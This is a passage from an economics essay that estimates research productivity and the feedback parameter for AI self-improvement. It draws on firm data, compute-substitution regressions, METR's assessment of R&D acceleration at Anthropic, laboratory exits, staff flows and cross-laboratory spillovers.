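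Stock prices give more direct evidence that rivals lose. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) estimated the value of US patents from 1926 to 2010 using the reaction of the owner's share price to news about them. Patents worth more to their owners also received more citations. High values were associated with substantial growth, but also with creative destruction, in which new products displace old ones and the firms that rely on them. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues' 2012 working paper of the same title reports more of this displacement than earlier research had found. Adding up the values of all patents would therefore exaggerate what they are worth to firms as a group. If a patent adds $10 million to its owner's value and takes $6 million from rivals, firms together gain only $4 million.

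Business stealing may also have become more common as large firms have grown. In Weiss (2023), *Market Concentration, Growth, and Acquisitions*, firms choose how much to direct their research at competitors' products. Larger firms in this model produce less growth for each product they displace, so stronger incentives for them to innovate can explain a substantial part of the recent slowdown in US growth. Paron (2025) explains similar facts in almost the opposite way, with a model in which research itself becomes less productive, firms spend less on it and more on buying other firms, and production shifts to the most efficient companies. This raises total stock market value even as growth slows.

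The two models differ on whether research has become less productive or firms have merely redirected it toward taking business from each other. Both are consistent with slow growth and rising concentration. But Paron's results suggest that market value is a poor guide to the *trend* in ideas, because it can rise sharply while research is becoming less productive.

### An economy-wide calculation

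Another way to deal with business stealing and spillovers is to study the whole economy instead of individual firms. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, compare what an economy spends on innovation with the growth it gets. Sales that one firm takes from another cancel out in total output, which already includes the gains from knowledge that passes between firms.

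Imagine that all research pauses for a year and then resumes where it left off, so that every later advance arrives a year late. The economy saves one year's R&D and loses one year's growth for good. Discounting future losses, the benefit of a dollar of research is:

benefit per dollar = (growth rate / discount rate) / (R&D as a share of output)

With growth of 1.5 per cent, a discount rate of 5 per cent and R&D at 3 per cent of output, each dollar of R&D brings $10 of benefits. If the benefits take ten years to arrive, this falls to about $6. Jones and Summers also allow for the new equipment firms need to use new ideas, and for growth that comes from experience instead of research. Even on conservative assumptions, they find it hard to get an average return below $4 per dollar. Including better health and benefits to other countries can raise it above $20.

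In the same example, the growth model gives an annual return of 50 per cent, close to the 55 to 58 per cent from firm data. This agreement is encouraging because the methods share so little, but it is also partly luck. The firm estimates measure the return on an extra dollar of R&D at listed companies, while Jones and Summers calculate the average return on all research, which will be higher if additional research is less productive. If measured R&D caused only half of the growth, their method would give 25 per cent instead of 50.

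### Why a return in dollars gives neither λ nor β

A high social return means that society gains from more research. It doesn't say how quickly progress gets harder. In the idea production function, 1 per cent more research this year raises this year's growth by λ per cent of its usual rate. The gain then fades at a rate of β times the growth rate. If later research follows its original path:

benefit per extra dollar = λ · (growth rate / R&D share) / (discount rate + β · growth rate)

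With the same growth rate and R&D share, and a discount rate of 5 per cent net of economic growth, an extra dollar of R&D is worth $5.26 both when λ is 1 and β is 3 and when λ is 0.75 and β is about 1.42. The feedback parameter r is 0.33 in the first case and 0.53 in the second, so even a perfect estimate of the dollar return wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two cases.

The elasticities behind the return are more useful. When past research never loses its value, r equals the elasticity of productivity to the R&D stock, which is θ + τ when firms learn from one another. The values in the 2019 study give an r of about 0.25, many times higher than θ alone. This estimate is probably still too low for the economy as a whole, because year effects remove the effect of any knowledge that reaches all firms equally.

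## What has been estimated from AI laboratories

The r of about 0.25 describes listed US firms up to 2015, nearly all of them outside AI. An r for AI research has to come from a few AI laboratories, which publish much less than a listed manufacturer does. Estimates from their data have so far put r both above and below 1, and have given opposite answers on whether more researchers can make up for scarce computing power.

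### What the laboratories disclose

The newest company accounts are in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November ahead of its public share offering. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, slower growth and an operating loss. As a listed company, Anthropic will report R&D on the same terms as the firms in Compustat, but the decade averages that Bloom and colleagues use will take years to build up.

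Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found staff costs in older accounts for two other laboratories, DeepMind (2014 to 2023) and OpenAI (2016 to 2018, when it was still a nonprofit). For most other inputs, economists rely on outsiders' estimates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list the existing estimates and what they would like laboratories to publish. In the table, "compute" means computing power, and algorithmic efficiency rises when a model needs less compute to reach the same capability.

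| Data | What exists | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Anthropic: $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Disclosed |
| Staff costs | DeepMind 2014–2023, OpenAI 2016–2018 | Disclosed |
| Model releases | Dates and test scores of public models | Disclosed |
| Headcount | Two- to threefold growth a year | Outside estimates, for all staff |
| Training compute | Four- to fivefold growth a year since 2010 | Outside estimates, uncertain after 2024 |
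| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5-fold to tenfold growth a year | Outside estimates |
| Compute for experiments | Between 25 and 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 | A press report and an outside estimate |
| Compute for running AI researchers | At OpenAI, the share used for coding rose 100-fold in six months | Disclosed as a growth rate only |

The range for experiments is so wide partly because the two sources define them differently. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute in 2024 and $3 billion on training. Epoch AI counts any training that didn't directly produce a released model as an experiment, which makes about 90 per cent of the compute experimental. The ratio of research to training is 1:3 in The Information's figures and 9:1 in Epoch AI's, a 27-fold difference.

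### Growth per researcher from revenue

The Information also reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024. Counting salaries and research compute as R&D gives $1.7 billion, or 17,000 effective researchers at an illustrative graduate wage of $100,000. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year. At 3.5-fold, revenue grows by 250 per cent:

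250 / 17,000 = 0.015 percentage points of growth per researcher

If training compute also counts as R&D, OpenAI has 47,000 effective researchers and the figure drops to 0.005.

Estimating the trend in research productivity doesn't require dollar figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. If revenue growth held steady while research effort grew as fast as staff, growth per researcher fell by 57 per cent a year. In the logarithmic terms that Bloom and colleagues use, the fall is 85 per cent a year, against about 9 per cent for their listed firms. But r would be ln(3.5)/0.85, or about 1.5, so OpenAI's research could accelerate even while it appeared much less productive every year.

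Anthropic's figures are even less stable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026), its annualised revenue was $4 billion in July 2025 and over $9 billion by January 2026, and it told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July. Revenue grew 2.25-fold in the first half-year and, if the forecast was right, about 5.6-fold in the second, so the logarithmic growth rate roughly doubled, from 0.81 to 1.71. If staff grew 1.6-fold between the two half-years, growth per researcher rose by about a third. Revenue growth then slowed in the third quarter, which would have lowered growth per researcher again.

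Most of that swing probably reflects when customers bought AI products rather than how quickly researchers found ideas. A laboratory's revenue, like any firm's, can come from customers taken from rivals, and it can miss savings passed on through lower prices. A laboratory can also raise its revenue by renting enough chips to serve people who were already waiting.

Revenue also does not determine research budgets closely enough for the figure of 1.5 to describe a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, rather than customers, finance most of the laboratories' spending.

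### Whether researchers can replace compute

AI research needs people (or AI systems doing their work) to think of ideas, and compute to test them. If AI multiplies the thinking but the number of chips stays fixed, a shortage of experiments may limit progress. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily one input replaces the other.

They use the elasticity of substitution, ε. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use ε per cent more compute per employee. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. The condition for explosive progress on fixed hardware then depends on ε:

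| ε | Condition for explosive progress |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's weight in research above 1 |
| Below 1 | β below zero |

For example, if r is 1.5 and labour has a weight of one-half, progress would explode if ε were 2 but not if it were 1, because 1.5 × 0.5 is 0.75, which is less than 1. If ε is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Human researchers alone could then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

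Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. They built the five inputs like this:

- **Staff.** Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and don't separate researchers from other employees.
- **Training compute.** They add up Epoch AI's estimates for each laboratory's notable models in a year, and repeat the previous year's figure if it released nothing major.
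- **Research compute.** They take one-third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on the single ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.
- **Wages.** Where accounts are missing, they use job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports, and assume that salary is 40 per cent of total pay.
- **Price of compute.** They use the rental price of the chips that each laboratory was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.

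Each laboratory gets its own constant, and the first version of the regression is:

log(research compute / staff) = constant + ε · log(wage / price of compute)

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Suppose compute halves in price while those models need four times as much of it. Each such experiment now costs twice as much, although compute itself is cheaper. This adds a term for training compute:

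log(research compute / staff) = constant + ε · log(wage / price of compute) + (1 − ε) · log(training compute)

The two versions lead to opposite conclusions. These are the estimates of ε, with standard errors in brackets:

| Sample or method | Observations | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
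| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different price of compute | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The years listed for the four laboratories add up to 25 observations, not 27. If ε is 2.58, doubling the relative price of labour would raise compute per employee sixfold. If ε is zero, compute per employee would not change, and extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments. A negative ε is impossible in the model, but the main estimate is well within one standard error of zero.

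Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. That description fits the second version but overstates the similarity in the first, where a different way of calculating the price of compute lowers ε from above 1 to 0.89. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out 1. When they simulate errors in the underlying data, the standard errors of the main estimates roughly double, to 0.66 and 0.42.

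The second version has a deeper problem because research compute is always one-third of training compute in these data, so every laboratory can run the same number of full-size experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why this version accounts for 98 per cent of the variation. It therefore tests only whether headcount responds to relative prices once training compute is taken into account.

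They also caution that laboratories' choices may affect the prices they face, that growth in training compute drives much of the variation, and that their model treats all workers as equally skilled.

One critic calculated in a public comment that the method implies about $30 million of research compute at OpenAI over 2023 and 2024, though the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that the regression constant absorbs any error that doesn't vary with relative prices, but agreed that the gap should make people less confident in the estimates. This holds if the data understate compute by the same factor every year. If the understatement grew as chips became cheaper, the estimate of ε would be wrong too.

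Another critic questioned whether laboratories minimise costs. The critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise output by 50 per cent and doubling its chips by only 18 per cent, yet Anthropic spends more on chips. Whitfill conceded that the cost of hiring quickly could distort the estimates, and suggested controlling for the previous year's staff.

A third objection, to the theory, is that better software may make both experiments and AI researchers cheaper. If it doubles both inputs, fixed hardware is no longer a bottleneck, and r above 1 is enough for an explosion even when ε is zero. The reply accepted this for the first version and acknowledged that its estimate would then be wrong because it understates how fast compute got cheaper. In the second version, the gain cancels out because better software also leads laboratories to train more capable models, though a laboratory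 could avoid this by holding its models' capability fixed.

The four-laboratory data therefore give no estimate of λ, β or r. They are relevant to whether r above 1 would be enough, but they don't settle that question.

### Estimates of r

Most estimates of r use data for the whole field. According to Whitfill and Wu, Epoch AI's work on several kinds of software allows for an r above 1, but the evidence is imperfect and differs from one kind to another. Forethought's model uses values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for the compute that experiments need. It starts from training efficiency across the field, not from the record of any one laboratory.

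Cunningham and colleagues combine field and laboratory data. They assume steady growth, so r is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. For efficiency, they use a field-wide estimate that the compute needed to train a model of given quality falls by two-thirds each year. For research effort, they use staff growth at several frontier laboratories and growth in the world's stock of AI chips, each roughly threefold a year:

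r = ln(3) / ln(3) = 1

The agreement between the two growth rates is partly a matter of which efficiency estimate they chose. Keeping research effort at threefold growth, the other estimates they list give a wide range:

| What the efficiency estimate covers | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
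| Initial training across the field | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead measures the fall in the compute needed to run a finished model. This is closer to the quantity needed for r, because the compute each model uses determines how many AI researchers the same chips can support. The paper's main source uses the prices of openly available models to track the cost of achieving a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding hardware improvements, efficiency grew by 1.17 log points a year, or 3.2-fold. Because that figure covers few models over a short period, the paper pools it with three estimates from training, which lowers the estimate to 0.92 log points a year.

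Dividing the pooled figure by OpenAI's staff growth of 0.85 gives an r of about 1.1, and using the main source alone gives about 1.4. Both calculations ignore growth in compute for experiments and divide a whole field's progress by one laboratory's staff growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that rapid growth in compute may have biased existing estimates of r upward.

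Even an r above 1 leads to acceleration only if better software raises research effort in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two other numbers and ask whether the product exceeds 1:

r × (rise in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per log point of efficiency)

The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to measure capability. A 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency (one log point) adds about 6.5 points to the index. With r at 1, each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent for progress to accelerate by itself. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity over a period in which the company's models rose by 16 points, or about 9 per cent per point. Multiplying r, the gain per index point and the index points per log point gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, which is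 below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion that the loop wasn't yet sustaining itself. They also expect the response to grow as models improve. But the conclusion also depends on r. With the tenfold efficiency estimate, r is 2.1 and the product rises to about 1.2, above the threshold.

### An outside evaluator inside Anthropic

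Outsiders can't see a laboratory's unreleased models or how it uses its compute. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got much more access in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October and conducted about fifteen interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, including training compute by type of work, test scores for internal models and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its staff.

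The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9. Considering all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

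These estimates depend on which models are included, just as Compustat estimates depend on which firms are included. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

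METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. A summary of the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the cuts include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

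Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, shows how much selective disclosure can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher true figure plausible, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

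A doubled pace isn't an estimate of r, which also requires the growth of research effort, including the work AI does. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much that effort must have risen:

1. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute keeps growing at the same rate, efficiency must grow three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
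2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has an exponent of one-half, so tripling the pace requires nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. If that figure is right, twelve times the labour and three times the pace would give a λ for labour alone of ln(3)/ln(12), or 0.44. If the true gain was only sixfold, λ would be 0.61. Both values would be somewhat too low if ideas became harder to find during the year, because the calculation attributes that slowdown to λ instead of β.

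## Correcting an estimate that rests on a few laboratories

The λ of 0.44 derived from Cotra's figures describes one company, Anthropic, as it rose to the front of its field. Other laboratory estimates rest on two to four companies, which researchers mostly study because they lead today. The problems that distort estimates for listed firms also arise here, and with so few laboratories, a single unusual one can change the estimate.

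### Laboratories that left the frontier

The four laboratories in Whitfill and Wu's data all still train advanced models. Several other laboratories have since merged, lost their founders or stopped training large models:

| Laboratory | What happened | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman left to lead Microsoft's AI work in 2024 | $1.3 billion raised |
| Adept | Its co-founders and most of its team left for Amazon in 2024 | Over $415 million raised |
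| Character.AI | Its founders returned to Google in August 2024, and it stopped building its own models | – |
| 01.AI | It stopped pre-training large language models in March 2025 | – |
| AI21 Labs | It halted its Jamba language models and laid off 110 of 180 staff in May 2026 | About $336 million raised |
| Aleph Alpha | It moved from frontier models to integration software, then agreed to merge with Cohere in September 2026 | – |
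| xAI | SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and it still develops the Grok models | About $9.6 billion spent in 2025 |

Cost was a common reason for leaving. According to rokosbas's *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era*, Adept said that building foundation models would have required raising so much capital that it would have lost focus on its product. Inflection had 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which mhdempsey argues in *Bitter Lessons From HALO'd Companies* were clearly not enough. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* cites industry estimates that AI21's revenue stayed below $50 million a year.

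An exit doesn't always look like a failure in financial data. Aleph Alpha had less than €1 million of revenue in 2023, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), but it exited through a merger that Deutscher describes as a $20 billion deal in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (2026). An economist who measured ideas by market value could easily record this exit as a success.

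Adding the small laboratories would barely change an average weighted by spending. Inflection, Adept and AI21 together raised about $2 billion, half of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025 alone. They would matter more in an average that counts every laboratory equally.

xAI is large enough to matter in either average. The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story* gives it an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, which implies spending of about $9.6 billion, and revenue growth of about 22 per cent. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses that year at $9.7 billion, and InterCapital reports that its annualised revenue went from $1 billion to $9 billion, a rise of 800 per cent. Dividing growth by total spending gives, in percentage points per billion dollars:

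Anthropic: 800 / 9.7 = 82

xAI: 22 / 9.6 = 2.3

both together: (800 + 22) / (9.7 + 9.6) = 43

Including one struggling laboratory therefore cuts the estimate by almost half. The comparison is rough, because the two growth rates are based on different measures of revenue and xAI's spending includes that of the social network X, with which it had merged.

The effect of adding failed laboratories on the feedback parameter r depends on whose progress the calculation uses. If it uses each laboratory's own progress, r will usually fall. Suppose a successful laboratory triples both its research and its software efficiency, so its r is 1. A failed one also triples its research but improves its software efficiency only 1.5-fold, so its r is ln(1.5)/ln(3), or 0.37. The average of the two is 0.68.

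If the calculation uses the progress of the whole field, adding failed laboratories can raise r. Suppose the surviving laboratories grow from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 while a laboratory with 500 researchers fails, and 300 of those researchers join the survivors while 200 leave the field. If the field's software efficiency doubles, the survivors' figures give an r of 1, but they include the 300 transfers as new research effort. The whole field grew only from 1,500 researchers to 2,000, which gives an r of ln(2)/ln(1.33), or 2.4.

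An economist can check for both errors by choosing laboratories based on what they had done by an early date. For example, the sample could include every laboratory that had released its own large language model by the end of 2022, which would add AI21 and Aleph Alpha. The economist can then follow each laboratory to the present, tracing the staff of absorbed laboratories into the companies that hired them, and publish the estimate with and without the laboratories that dropped out.

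### Staff moves, new hires and shifting budgets

Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, went back to Google in 2024 and left for OpenAI in 2026. Headcount data therefore count him as an addition to research at three laboratories in about two years. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports how common such moves are, using figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

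These moves cancel out across the field but not within a laboratory, so the choice of laboratory has a large effect on r. The table below divides the same progress, a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency, by different growth rates from the Zeki data:

| Whose research staff | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | 97% | 1.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 4.6 |
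| The whole sector | 23% | 5.3 |

All four values of r are too high as estimates of the returns to research, because they ignore the growth of compute. The sector figure also describes hiring, which may not match the growth of total staff. But the values vary fourfold depending on the denominator, which is a good reason to measure progress and research for the same group, whether that is a whole field or a single laboratory.

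New staff also bring knowledge. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence of "learning by hiring", in which firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that already have it. The old employer paid for the research behind this know-how, but an estimate based on the new employer's accounts counts it as a product of the new employer's research. The estimate is therefore too high for a laboratory that attracts rivals' staff.

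Anthropic is the clearest case of a laboratory gaining staff from its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who stay. The laboratories that lose engineers may therefore look less productive than their methods would otherwise make them.

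Economists can measure these flows with employment records. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) traces AI workers through about 460 million US job records and links two firms if one has hired at least one AI worker from the other in the past five years. That rule suits a sample of thousands of firms, but it would probably link almost every pair among a few leading laboratories. For those laboratories, an economist should count the people who moved and add the research growth of their former employers to the regression.

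Fast hiring causes a different error because new staff take time to become useful. If Anthropic's research staff grow by 152 per cent in a year and nobody leaves, 60 per cent of them have been there for less than a year. If a newcomer does half as much as an established colleague, the laboratory's effective research staff is 30 per cent smaller than its headcount. At DeepMind's growth rate of 27 per cent, the shortfall is 11 per cent. A laboratory that slowed from the faster rate to the slower one would seem to become 28 per cent more productive per head, even if nobody had better ideas. Giving recent hires a lower weight in the headcount tests how much this affects the estimate.

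Headcounts can also hide a shift from research to products. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that such a shift took place as the laboratory organised itself around its Gemini models. Whitfill and Wu's results are unbiased only if the ratio of researchers to other staff stays constant. If a laboratory triples its staff while the share of researchers falls from 70 to 50 per cent, its research staff grow only 2.1-fold. If software efficiency also triples, r is 1 when calculated from total headcount and 1.4 when calculated from research staff.

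Computing budgets have the same problem on a larger scale. Sacra reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against $4.4 billion a year earlier. This 4.3-fold rise combines research with serving customers. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 put R&D at $4.1 billion and serving at $2.7 billion, so research took 60 per cent of the compute. If its share then fell to 40 per cent, research compute grew 2.8-fold:

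using all compute: r = ln(3) / ln(4.3) = 0.75

using research compute: r = ln(3) / ln(2.8) = 1.05

The assumed fall in the research share is enough to move r across the threshold of 1. Part of the extra spending also went on higher prices, since Anthropic attributed its lower third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Both effects make spending grow faster than research compute, so using spending growth to estimate r makes it look too low.

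One year's budget also cannot establish the research share for other years, because a laboratory's split between final training and experiments can change with one release. Epoch AI estimates that a single video model, Hailuo 02, took about 40 per cent of the training compute of the Chinese company MiniMax in 2025.

Leaving out AI's own work biases r in the opposite direction, making it too high, because human headcount now understates the growth of research effort. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025, though they considered this borderline for 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month by October 2026. An estimate should therefore show staff, research compute and AI labour separately before combining them, so that readers can try other weights.

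### Customers won and methods copied

A laboratory's revenue can grow at a rival's expense. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Mythos model has been displacing Grok on the US federal government's procurement list. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI in annualised revenue by the middle of the year. Much of Anthropic's gain came from new demand in a fast-growing market, but some was business stealing. An estimate can correct for this by adding up revenue and research across all the laboratories, including those losing customers, so that revenue taken from a rival is offset by the rival's loss.

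The laboratories' revenue figures need adjusting before they are added together. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that when a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft sells access to a laboratory's models, Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI recorded only 20 per cent before 2026. Under those rules, if customers spent $100 million on each laboratory's models this way, Anthropic would report $100 million and OpenAI $20 million. Customers switching from OpenAI to Anthropic would therefore look like market growth even if total spending stayed the same.

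Knowledge, like customers, moves easily between laboratories, and for years much of it moved through publication, but the laboratories have become more secretive. Nolan notes that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems. If rivals learn less from each other as a result, each laboratory's measured research productivity will fall.

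Followers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek is one of the four laboratories in Whitfill and Wu's data, so its recorded research inputs may leave out work that OpenAI paid for.

Followers catch up fast, whatever the route. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026, the best models with openly available weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Some of this catching up comes from the followers' own research rather than from copying.

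Suppose a leading laboratory has 1,000 researchers and a follower with 100 stays exactly four months behind it. Both improve at the same rate, so the follower's growth per researcher is ten times as high. If the follower depends on copying the leader, its progress will slow soon after the leader's does, and its growth per researcher is weak evidence of what 100 researchers could achieve alone.

Yearly data can't show how much of a follower's progress comes from a leader's discoveries, because a follower may adopt in July what a leader discovered in March. With dated model releases, an economist could relate the follower's progress to the leader's progress four to seven months earlier and see how much is left for the follower's own research to explain. Since the lag differs between general ability and cybersecurity, the test should cover several skills.

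### Own research and rivals' research

A simple model shows what these flows do to a regression. Let each laboratory's progress depend on its own research growth and on that of its rivals:

progress = a · (own research growth) + b · (average research growth of the others)

If laboratories learn from each other, b is positive. If progress means revenue and they take each other's customers, b is negative. Here are four laboratories in one year, with a at 0.3 and b at 0.4:

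| Laboratory | Own research growth | Average of the others | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| X | 20% | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| Y | 30% | 23.3% | 18.3% |
| Z | 40% | 20% | 20% |

Laboratory Z expanded its research by 30 points more than W but made only 5 points more progress. A regression that compares laboratories within a year would give an estimate of 5/30, or 0.17, although the true effect of a laboratory's own research is 0.3. The estimate is too low because the laboratory that expands most has the slowest-growing rivals, so it has less to learn from them.

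For any number of laboratories N, let M be the average research growth of all of them. The average for the others is then (N · M − own growth)/(N − 1), and substituting this into the model gives:

progress = [a − b/(N−1)] · (own research growth) + [b · N/(N−1)] · M

M is the same for every laboratory in a given year, so year effects absorb the last term. The regression recovers a − b/(N−1). If all the laboratories expand their research together, though, progress rises by a + b for each point of research growth:

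| Measure of progress | a | b | Regression with year effects | All expand together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with shared knowledge | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| Revenue, with business stealing | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.37 | 0.1 |

For joint expansion, the regression gives a quarter of the true effect in the software case and almost four times the true effect in the revenue case.

If one laboratory automates its research while the others stand still, its progress depends only on a, which is 0.3. If they all automate, it depends on a + b. The regression coefficient is right for a transfer between laboratories, where one gains the research growth that another loses. Something like this happened when SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the Colossus data centres built to train Grok. Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026) puts the payments at $1.25 billion a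 month. In the software example, moving 10 points of research growth from a rival to Anthropic would raise Anthropic's progress by 3 points through its own research and lower it by 1.3 points because it could learn less from the rival, a net gain of 1.7.

The distinction matters for r, which equals progress divided by research growth when growth is steady. Suppose a and b are both 0.6. If one laboratory automates alone, its r is 0.6 and its progress slows. If all four automate, r is 1.2 and progress accelerates. The regression estimate of 0.4 would make acceleration seem a long way off.

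The error shrinks as the sample grows. With the software values, the regression gives −0.1 for two laboratories, which would mean that research harms the firm that owns it, and 0.26 for ten. With the roughly 700 firms that Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen studied, it gives 0.3.

A regression with year effects can't estimate a and b separately if every laboratory learns equally from all the others. Dropping the year effects and adding the rivals' average research growth would allow estimates of both, but anything else that helps all laboratories at once, such as a better generation of chips, would then inflate b. A more promising approach is to use data on staff moves to estimate how much each laboratory learns from each rival. If Anthropic learns mostly from DeepMind and DeepSeek mostly from OpenAI, the research they learn from differs within a year, so the year effects no longer absorb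 it.

Without such data, an economist can still report a range. If the regression gives 0.17 for four laboratories and b could be anywhere from zero to 0.4, then a lies between 0.17 and 0.3, and a + b lies between 0.17 and 0.7. The data therefore constrain the effect of one laboratory automating alone far more tightly than the effect of a whole industry automating together.

### How much four laboratories can prove

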